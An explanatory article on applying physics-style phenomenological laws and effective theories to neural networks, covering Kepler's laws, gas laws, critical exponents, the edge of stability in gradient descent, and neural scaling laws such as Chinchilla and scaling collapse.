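# Physics-style phenomenology and effective theories of neural networks

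## What phenomenology and effective theory mean in physics

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They underlie most present-day artificial intelligence, including the language models behind chatbots. Engineers know every step of a network's arithmetic, but they generally cannot derive from it how well the network will perform after training. Some researchers treat this as a problem physicists have faced before, in studying matter made of very many simple parts. These researchers measure bulk quantities, look for simple regularities among them, and then build approximate theories to explain those regularities. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they expect this work to produce.

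The approach rests on two notions from physics, the phenomenological law and the effective theory.

### Kepler's laws

A phenomenological law is a compact formula that describes measurements well, even though no one can yet derive it from underlying causes. (Particle physicists also use "phenomenology" to mean working out what an established theory predicts for experiments.) Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion are the usual example. He published them between 1609 and 1621, working from the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of half the long axis of its ellipse.

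The last of these is a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Here T = k × a^(3/2), so a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to orbit it. The power 3/2 is called the exponent, and the constant k is called the coefficient, which sets the size of the result but not how fast it grows. By Kepler's figures, Saturn is 9.51 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The law then gives a period of 29.3 years, compared with his figure of 29.5.

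Kepler wrongly supposed that the Sun drove the planets round with magnetic fibres. His formula survived, and in the 1680s Isaac Newton derived all three of Kepler's laws from a force of attraction that weakens with the square of the distance. Unlike the fit, the derivation gave the coefficient in terms of the Sun's mass. This explained why Jupiter's moons obey the same law with the same exponent but a different coefficient, because they circle a different mass. The derivation also supplied a small correction for the mass of the planet itself, and showed that the equal-areas law holds for any force directed at the Sun, while the other two laws depend on the inverse square. Simon and colleagues list the laws of Snell, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm among others with a similar history.

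### The gas law

An effective theory is an approximate theory that keeps only what matters at a chosen level of detail and states where it stops being valid. The law PV = nRT is a small one. P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant that is the same for all gases. (In the theory of neural networks n usually means something else, the width of a layer.)

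A cubic centimetre of air holds more than ten billion billion molecules, but the law contains no information about any individual one. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) sketches a derivation that gives each molecule an average energy of motion proportional to the temperature, then adds up the momentum that the molecules deliver to the walls each second. The positions and speeds of individual molecules drop out of the sum. Strictly, the result applies to an imaginary gas of infinitely many particles, but it is accurate for real parcels of gas because they contain so many particles.

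It fails when the gas is dense. Molecules take up room and attract one another, and the sum above leaves out both facts. In his thesis of 1873 Johannes van der Waals put them back with two corrections:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − a(n/V)²

The constant b measures the room that the molecules take up and a the strength of their attraction; both differ from one substance to another. If ρ stands for the density n/V, the same equation reads

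PV/nRT = 1 + (b − a/RT)ρ + b²ρ² + b³ρ³ + …

The 1 on the right is the ideal gas law, and the terms after it are corrections. A series like this, which starts from a solvable case and adds corrections in powers of a small number (here bρ), is called a perturbative expansion. When bρ is 0.001, the term b²ρ² is one millionth and can be ignored. When bρ is 0.5, the powers shrink slowly (0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and stopping after one or two terms gives a poor answer. We can therefore judge how far to trust the theory from the size of the expansion parameter, without going back to the molecules.

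### Why fluids and magnets share exponents

Van der Waals's equation has a weak spot of its own. Heat a liquid together with its vapour in a closed vessel and their densities draw closer, until at a critical temperature Tc the difference disappears. For carbon dioxide this happens at 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres. Just below that point the difference follows a power law:

density of liquid − density of vapour = coefficient × (Tc − T)^β

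The equation, with an amendment by James Clerk Maxwell, gives β = 1/2. Thomas Andrews's measurements on carbon dioxide, made before van der Waals wrote, fit a value much nearer 1/3. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared seven fluids and found that 1/3 fitted reasonably well and 1/2 clearly did not. He also confirmed that fluids behave alike when each one's temperature and density are measured in units of its own critical values. Physicists call it a scaling collapse when rescaled curves from different systems fall onto one curve. According to Kadanoff, for decades few people worried about the wrong exponent, because no rival theory gave a different value.

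Van der Waals's theory is inaccurate near the critical point because it assumes that only the average pull of the surroundings acts on each molecule. Near that point, the density of the surroundings fluctuates too much for this assumption to hold. Denser and thinner patches of many sizes form at once and scatter light, which turns a clear fluid milky.

Magnets show the same exponent. In a uniaxial magnet, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or "spin", that points one way or the other along a fixed axis. As the material warms toward a critical temperature, its overall magnetization falls to zero, again as a power β of the distance from that temperature. The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* collects measurements of β, which are 0.324, 0.327 and 0.341 for boiling fluids and roughly 0.32 to 0.34 for uniaxial magnets. Theory gives 0.3265. The fluid value of 0.341 differs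 from this by much more than its stated error, but the agreement is still far closer than one would expect of substances with such different internal forces.

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but preserves the large-scale behaviour. Suppose a grid has 81 spins, each up or down, and neighbours tend to line up. We can divide the grid into nine blocks of nine and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its members point. The nine new spins still tend to line up with their neighbours, though with a different strength. Leo Kadanoff introduced this construction in the 1960s, and around 1970 Kenneth Wilson turned it into a method of calculation by repeating the step indefinitely and tracking every kind of interaction that might appear. The renormalization group is this process of coarse-graining repeatedly and following how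 the system's description changes.

Most details of the original material shrink at each step and soon stop mattering, while a few grow. Systems that differ only in the shrinking details end up with the same description, and therefore the same exponents, and form a universality class. Carbon dioxide and a uniaxial magnet belong to the same class because a small region of fluid is either dense or thin, much as a spin is either up or down. Their critical temperatures and coefficients still differ. Changing the number of dimensions or the symmetry of the system does change the exponent, and β is 1/8 for a two-dimensional sheet of such spins.

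Other methods give the same critical exponents. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) attributes the most precise values for this class to the conformal bootstrap, which narrows them down by requiring mathematical consistency at the critical point.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of several incoming signals by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on how the sum compares with a threshold. The weights and thresholds are the parameters, and N is their total number. Neurons side by side form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth ℓ is the number of layers. A million weights connect two layers of width 1,000, so N grows quickly, and large modern systems have hundreds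 of billions of parameters.

Before training, the program draws the network's parameters at random from a simple distribution, which is called random initialization. The network computes nothing useful yet. Because another draw would produce a different function, theorists often calculate statistics over all the networks the draw could produce.

Training then changes the parameters by gradient descent. For each parameter the program works out how the error on the training data would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error:

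new value = old value − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training takes many such steps, each usually using a small batch of the data.

A language model's data are text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the network takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 1/2, and 2.30 if it was 1/10. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy, and the average on text outside the training data is the test loss, L. The test loss cannot reach zero, because people may continue a sentence in more than one way. The irreducible loss, E, is what would remain however large the model and its dataset became. D is the number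 of training tokens, and the training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters.

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, compare neural networks to the steam engine. Engineers learned the laws of thermodynamics from observation before Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs derived them from the motion of molecules. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because programmers create the neurons and can read every weight, whereas the existence of molecules was once disputed. Researchers still need a way to derive the behaviour of the whole network from these known parts.

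Neural networks also become simpler in an infinite limit. As the width n goes to infinity, each neuron sums so many signals that their individual variations average out, and many properties of the network become exactly calculable. In the simplest version of this limit, however, the features, meaning the signals that the inner layers compute from an input, stay at their random starting values even while the output improves. Researchers call training lazy when the features barely move and rich when they change substantially. Other ways of taking the limit keep training rich. Roberts and Yaida instead study finite networks by adding corrections in powers of 1/n, much as one corrects the ideal gas law in powers of the density. They find that the first correction is accurate when the ratio of depth to width, ℓ/n, is small, and that the expansion breaks down when the ratio is large.

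### How to read a log-log plot

Researchers usually draw power laws on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal factors: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose that the test loss depends on the number of parameters as

L = E + A/N^α_N

where A is a coefficient and α_N the scaling exponent, the power with which the reducible part of the loss, L − E, falls as N grows. (α_D is the corresponding exponent for D.) Taking logarithms gives

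log(L − E) = log A − α_N × log N

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope is −α_N, and A sets its height. With invented but convenient numbers, α_N = 0.1 and E = 1.7, the values come out as follows.

| Parameters N | log₁₀ N | L − E | log₁₀(L − E) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2.70 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 0.79 | −0.1 | 2.49 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 0.63 | −0.2 | 2.33 |
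| 100 billion | 11 | 0.50 | −0.3 | 2.20 |

Each tenfold increase in N lowers the logarithm of L − E by 0.1, so the points lie on a line of slope −0.1. At that slope, a network needs a thousand times as many parameters to halve its reducible loss.

The total loss L does not lie on a straight line. Its logarithm falls by 0.034, then 0.029, then 0.025. This bend is slight enough to miss by eye, especially when the points are noisy. Estimating the exponent therefore requires estimating E as well, and an error in E changes the slope.

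### The approaches and the main objection

Several lines of research apply these ideas to neural networks. Work on neural scaling laws fits power laws to the test loss of models of different sizes and treats the fitted curves as phenomenological laws. Perturbation theory starts from the infinite-width limit and calculates the corrections due to finite width. A more experimental programme trains models on synthetic text generated by known rules, so that the experimenter knows exactly what there is to learn. Other researchers apply the renormalization group to networks or their data and ask whether different networks form universality classes. The main objection to this research is that a curve can fit the measurements closely without explaining why a network behaves as it does.

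## The case for finding regularities first

Newton had to infer the force on the planets from their motion, whereas researchers who study neural networks already know the rule that updates every parameter. Simon and colleagues rest much of their case for learning mechanics on this difference. A training run has four ingredients: the architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the data, the loss that training is meant to lower, and the learning rule with its starting values and settings. Researchers can inspect all four, record every step of the run, then change one ingredient and run it again.

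Proponents of finding regularities first argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex, even though every part of it can be observed. Billions of parameters affect one another at every step, the outcome depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate, and nobody has a simple description of what a large body of text or images contains. They therefore recommend measuring quantities that summarize a whole network, such as its test loss, because these follow simple laws more often than individual weights do. Even so, most such quantities follow no simple law, or follow one that people notice only after plotting the quantity against the right variable.

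### Top-down and bottom-up theory

Simon and colleagues distinguish two ways of building theory. Bottom-up theory starts from the mathematics of training and works out the consequences in cases simple enough to solve. One such case is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. For certain starting weights and data, theorists can solve its training equations exactly, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

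Top-down theorists start from a measured pattern and look for its cause. For example, late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer produces almost the same signals for every image in a class, and the class averages are equally far apart. Experimenters reported this pattern, called neural collapse, in 2020. Theorists later showed that it minimizes the cross-entropy loss when training also includes a small penalty on large weights.

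Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. To be fundamental, its assumptions must eventually follow from the description of training itself, so a formula that merely fits does not qualify. To be mathematical and predictive, it must make exact quantitative statements that simple, repeatable experiments can check. A useful theory would greatly reduce the trial and error in choosing training settings, help people design datasets, and give AI safety work a firmer foundation. A humble one would state where it breaks down, and Simon and colleagues expect theirs to break down for many small or specially constructed networks.

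In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Ziming Liu (2025) compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, when the task was still to observe, and considers it premature to talk of a Newtonian mechanics. He partly blames publication culture, in which an observation that does not improve performance gets published only if it is very surprising or holds across many settings, and researchers discard the rest. He would rather they shared partial results from toy models small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

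Liu also has a looser standard for understanding. In *Physics of AI – How to Begin* (2026), he counts an explanation as a success when its predictions broadly agree with new experiments, and he sometimes accepts a prediction that only gets the trend right. He doesn't present the approach as a doctrine, and in *When should I use physics of AI?* (2026) he says to use it "when it works."

Liu gives the edge of stability as an example of a phenomenon that holds across many settings. It is also the clearest case so far of a regularity in training that people measured first and partly explained later.

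### Sharpness and the learning rate

Suppose a network had a single parameter x and its training loss were f(x) = ½Sx². The number S is the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides of the valley rise. The slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each step multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηS. If S is less than 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks toward zero. If S is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. For example, with a curvature S of 20 and a start at x = 1, a learning rate η of 0.09 makes the factor −0.8, and the next three values of x are −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51. A learning rate of 0.11 makes the factor −1.2, and the next three values are −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, with the magnitude growing without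 limit.

A real network has many parameters, and the curvature differs from one direction to another. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, contains these curvatures. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The same calculation applies separately to each of the Hessian's principal directions, so according to textbook theory, gradient descent should work only while the sharpness stays below 2/η.

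Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set instead of a small sample. One of their networks had two hidden layers of width 200 and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. When the learning rate was low enough to keep training stable throughout, the sharpness rose almost continuously. They call this progressive sharpening.

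They then trained the same network at a learning rate of 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, as the one-parameter example predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. Unlike in the example, the swings did not grow forever. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, and the loss kept falling overall, with frequent short rises. This regime is called the edge of stability.

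When the learning rate was lowered partway through another run, from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit. This is strong evidence that the learning rate, rather than some natural limit of the network, had been holding the sharpness down. The plateau also appeared in eleven network variants trained on the photographs, in a small language model and in an artificial regression task. Momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step, has a different stability limit, and the sharpness levelled off at that limit when momentum was used.

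The stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, where η is the learning rate, has no coefficient to fit, unlike Kepler's law, whose k had to come from the data. Staying below this limit can also make training much slower. In a larger image classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

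### How the oscillations limit themselves

The one-parameter example goes wrong because it treats the curvature as constant. In a real network the curvature varies with the parameters, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that this variation prevents divergence.

Let w stand for all the weights at the centre of the swing, u for the sharpest direction, and x for the current distance from the centre along u. The gradient ∇f is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. At the displaced point it is approximately

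∇f(w + xu) = ∇f(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term on the right is the ordinary slope at the centre. The second drives the oscillation and changes sign with x, so it roughly cancels over two steps. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the textbook analysis omits. Here ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. This term does not cancel, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the term pushes the weights toward lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the swing.

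Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two quantities, the swing x and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η:

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(p − qx²/2)

Here p is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and q measures how strongly the swings lower it. While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, the swings grow. When x² exceeds 2p/q, the bracket turns negative and the sharpness starts to fall. Once it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, the equations are close to those ecologists use for predators and prey.

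A fuller version of the equations closely tracked the loss and sharpness of three small networks, two trained on images and one on text. It covers only one unstable direction at a time, however, and usually several directions reach the limit together and interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by averaging over the swings. For a single unstable direction their averaged path is

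dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swing. They find σ² by asking what value would hold the sharpness exactly at 2/η. The answer matches the swings they measured, and the predicted weights stay close to the real ones over long stretches of training. The method extends to any number of unstable directions.

The derivation is informal and relies on the experimental finding that sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Still, it predicts quantities that nobody used to construct it, such as the size of the swings and the path of the weights.

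### Why sharpness rises at all

Both theories assume progressive sharpening without explaining it. The two equations above require p to be positive, and Damian and colleagues assume that it is. Cohen, Damian and colleagues write that the rise in sharpness "remains theoretically unexplained". The account is therefore not yet fundamental by the standard of Simon and colleagues.

Researchers know some of the conditions that affect how much sharpness rises during training. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), it rises more when the training set is larger or the network is deeper. In the 2021 experiments, it rose less when the task was easy or the network was very wide. In the infinite-width limit with lazy training, it does not rise, because the Hessian barely changes. This suggests a connection with feature learning, which *SGD at the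 Edge of Stability* (2026) also draws.

Proofs exist only for much simpler systems. Theorists have derived progressive sharpening in deep linear networks, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny nonlinear classifier with particular starting values. The rise is not inevitable, since in the exactly solvable model in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), sharpness increases on average when the initial weights are small enough and decreases when they are large. Rescaling the target outputs can also reverse the direction.

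The plateau also has limits. With the small batches commonly used in practice, the sharpness does not settle at a single predictable value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. In *adversarial training*, the network learns from inputs altered to provoke mistakes. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports experiments in which the sharpness under this training rises at first and then oscillates with a downward trend.

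### Objections and replies

Most of these experiments use networks far smaller than a commercial language model. This is the main complaint in the online essay *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues. The reviewer finds that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew, and has given the builders of large language models little they can use. The reviewer adds that even a successful theory of this kind would not reveal which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

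Simon and colleagues agree that working up to large language models will take a long time, but they expect theories of single components to be useful before then. Their best example is the maximal update parameterization, or µP, a set of scaling rules that came from studying the infinite-width limit. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider. µP keeps it nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one. Imbue, a company where Simon works, wrote in its 2026 announcement of the paper that developers now use the rules to train large language models. The reviewer accepts µP as the notable exception but argues that trial and error or a simple toy model would have led to the same rules, and says that engineers had not found the theory useful. In a follow-up a few days later, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days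 ago)*, the reviewer called parts of the work on infinite width and depth much more interesting than expected.

Simon and colleagues answer the complaint that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that the networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Others object that a theory of weights and slopes cannot describe how a model behaves, which they think is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare their work to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and think all three are necessary. They also consider whether AI will work out the theory before people do. They expect people and AI systems to make the main advances together, and argue that human oversight of AI will need a theory humans can follow either way.

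Another objection is that the missing theory is a theory of data. No learning method does well on every conceivable dataset, so the success of neural networks must depend on some structure that real text and images share. One commenter on the review argued that the theory of networks is already sophisticated, and that its failure to extend to the largest models suggests that the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer replied that the learner must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues want both theories, and one of their open problems is which few statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns from it.

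The edge of stability lends some support to the demand for a theory of data. The level the sharpness would reach if nothing stopped it depends on the size and difficulty of the dataset, and nobody can yet calculate that level for a realistic network. But the plateau at 2/η is the same for photographs and text, and researchers could explain it without knowing what the data contained.

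## Scaling laws as phenomenological laws

Like the sharpness, the test loss L follows simple formulas. These neural scaling laws relate L to the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C. Their constants, however, differ between datasets, and researchers have to find them by fitting. Companies use the laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

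### Learning curves in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as the training data grow. They drew random subsets from large datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Each subset was about twice the size of the one before, and the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

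With too little data, models did no better than guessing. Beyond that point, the error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Translating German into English | wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Recognizing speech | wrong characters | 0.299 |
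| Classifying images | first guess wrong | 0.309 |
| Classifying images | first five guesses all wrong | 0.488 |

Ten times as much data therefore halves the share of images a model gets wrong on its first guess, but lowers word-prediction loss by only 14%. The exponent also depends on how one counts errors, as the two rows for images show. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1.

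Changing the network moved the curve up or down but didn't change its slope. Two quite different word-prediction networks had exponents within about 1% of each other. Kepler's law is similar in that only the coefficient changes from one system to another, but the exponents here vary with the task.

### Size, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to model size and compute. They worked with the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one factor limited the loss, it followed one of three formulas:

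L = (N_c/N)^0.076

L = (D_c/D)^0.095

L = (C_c/C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that serve as coefficients. The formula for compute assumes that each compute budget is used to train a model of the best size for that budget. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, according to the formula for size. The trends held over a factor of about a million in N and a hundred million in C, but over a much smaller range in D.

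These trends depended on choosing the right variable. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that represent the vocabulary and token positions from the parameter count N, because including them made the trend less clear. With that definition, the network's shape hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law. They hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying this "thermodynamics". The comparison is loose because N_c, D_c and C_c, unlike the gas constant, depend on how the text is tokenized.

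None of the three formulas contains an irreducible loss E. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves levelling off, though they knew this must happen eventually. Their exponents therefore describe how the total loss L falls, and we can't compare them directly with exponents for the reducible part, L − E.

### A formula with an irreducible loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

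L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α_N, is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters. The data term, B/D^α_D, is the further loss from taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. Keeping these two terms separate is an assumption, which implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size.

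The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28.

### Splitting a compute budget

Because C is roughly 6ND, a larger model must make do with fewer tokens when the budget is fixed. To find the best split, substitute D = C/6N into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α_N + B(6N/C)^α_D

Then set the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiply through by N. The result is

α_N × A/N^α_N = α_D × B/D^α_D

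At this point a slightly larger model would lower the size term by exactly as much as the loss of tokens would raise the data term. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(α_D/(α_N + α_D)) and D ∝ C^(α_N/(α_N + α_D))

The exponent for data appears in the numerator for model size, because when the data term shrinks quickly, a modest increase in data is enough and more of the budget can go to parameters. With Hoffmann's values, N grows as C^(0.28/0.62), or C^0.45, and D as C^0.55. (The paper prints 0.46 and 0.54, a difference that rounding could explain.)

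Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated how to split compute between model size and data in two ways that do not use the formula. In the first, they compared all the training curves to find the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss. The best model size N grew as compute to the power 0.50 by the first method and 0.49 by the second, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent gives a model more than five times larger, trained on less than twice the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents roughly triple both.

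DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The fitted formula gives the following losses, with the best split of Gopher's compute between parameters and data in the last row.

| Model | N | D | Size term | Data term | L |
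|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Best split | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.93 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on a broad set of exam questions. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but weaker evidence for the exact exponents, because only two large runs were compared and Chinchilla also used an improved version of the training algorithm.

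The last two rows of the table differ by less than 0.01 in loss, although one model has less than half the parameters of the other. The minimum is very flat, so small errors in the measured losses can change the estimated best size a lot. Even rounding the constants has an effect, since the values above give 32 billion parameters for the best split and the paper gives 40 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which most training runs lower gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, so short training looks worse than it is. Their models were also mostly smaller than Hoffmann's. The constants in Hoffmann's formula are disputed too, and *Chinchilla Scaling*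 (2024) re-estimated them from a partial reconstruction of the data.

The irreducible loss E accounts for another apparent conflict. With the best split, the reducible loss in Hoffmann's formula falls as C^−0.154. Yet nearly all the studies surveyed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) report an exponent near 0.05 when they fit a power law without E. At a budget of 10^20 operations, Hoffmann's formula gives a reducible loss of 0.91 and a total loss of 2.60. The slope of the total loss on a log-log plot is then 0.154 × 0.91/2.60, or 0.054 in magnitude, which is close to Kaplan's 0.050.

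### Loss curves that collapse

Both groups focused mainly on the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a more precise regularity in the whole curve of loss against training time. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on CIFAR-5M, a set of computer-generated images, and on records of chess games. They also trained multilayer perceptrons, stacks of fully connected layers, on an artificial regression task. They used the µP rules to adjust the learning rate and starting weights with network width, and trained each model on D* tokens, the compute-optimal number for its size.

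Larger models train for longer and finish with lower losses, so their curves lie apart on an ordinary plot. Qiu and colleagues rescaled both axes. If x is the fraction of training completed, the rescaled loss is

R(x) = [L(xD*) − E] / [L(D*) − E]

Every curve now ends at R = 1 when x = 1. The curves for different model sizes also agree almost exactly for x < 1, which is a scaling collapse like those seen in fluids.

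The condition for the best split explains why, at least when the learning rate stays constant. In that case the loss partway through a run is about the same as the loss of a shorter run that ended there, so the sum of a size term and a data term describes the entire curve. Let s be the size term. At the end of compute-optimal training the data term equals (α_N/α_D)s. Earlier, when the model has seen only a fraction x of its tokens, the data term is larger by a factor of x^−α_D. Therefore

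R(x) = [(α_N/α_D)s·x^−α_D + s] / [(α_N/α_D)s + s] = (α_N·x^−α_D + α_D)/(α_N + α_D)

Model size enters only through s, which cancels. With Hoffmann's exponents, for example, every model's reducible loss would be 1.50 times its final value a tenth of the way through training, and 1.12 times halfway through. Subtracting the wrong value of E would leave a constant in the fraction that doesn't cancel, and in the CIFAR-5M experiments, using a value of E far from the fitted one spoiled the collapse.

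Lowering the learning rate during training bends the curves away from this formula, but they still collapse. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of noise. Each step uses a small batch of data, so its estimate of the slope is partly random, and this randomness adds to the loss in proportion to the learning rate. They found that the noise, divided by the reducible loss, depends on x but barely on model size. A given schedule therefore changes all the curves by nearly the same factor. With one fitted constant, the noise model closely predicted the CIFAR-5M loss curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

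When the learning rate fell to zero, the agreement became tighter. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the unscaled reducible loss of a single model varied between runs that differed only in random seed. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It happens because each curve is divided by its own final loss. If random noise raises a run's loss late in training, it usually raises the final loss too, so the division cancels most of the noise. Noise from the steps between that point and the end of training doesn't cancel, but it is small when the learning rate is small.

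The collapse fails when the settings do not scale properly with model size. When Qiu and colleagues replaced µP with one learning rate for all widths in the multilayer perceptrons, the rescaled curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. For chess, the compute-optimal amount of data grew as N^1.02. When they made it grow as N^1.2, the final losses followed an only slightly worse scaling law, but the curves clearly separated. The shape of the curve is therefore a more sensitive test of the settings than the final loss.

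These models were small, and Qiu and colleagues asked for tests at larger scale. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on language models of about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed when models of different sizes had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same share of the run over which the training algorithm averages its updates. The published curves of Meta's Llama-2 models, which differ from one another in the last two respects, do not collapse.

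Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final loss without subtracting E, although the derivation above requires the subtraction. The collapse therefore seems more robust than this explanation of it. It also extends beyond text and chess, since *Abra* (2026) reports differences at or below the noise level for most of training in a family of image generators.

Engineers can use the common curve to check a run in progress. In one Cerebras model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. By comparing the run with a smaller model's curve, the team found that the trouble had begun near 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations, and they traced it to a numerical fault in the code. They also used partial curves to predict final losses, and could choose good settings after 10 to 30% of a run.

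### How far the laws reach

A fitted scaling law applies to one family of models, trained on one data mixture with one method. The training settings must suit every model size, and most of the data must not be repeated, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted runs that made less than one pass through their text. *InfoLaw* (2026) relaxes the conditions on data by adding data quality and repetition to the formula. It predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

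The best split between parameters and training tokens also takes only training compute into account. Hoffmann's results led to a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, but a smaller model takes less compute to run once trained. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that training on 234 tokens per parameter reaches the same loss with 62% fewer parameters but takes 67% more training compute.

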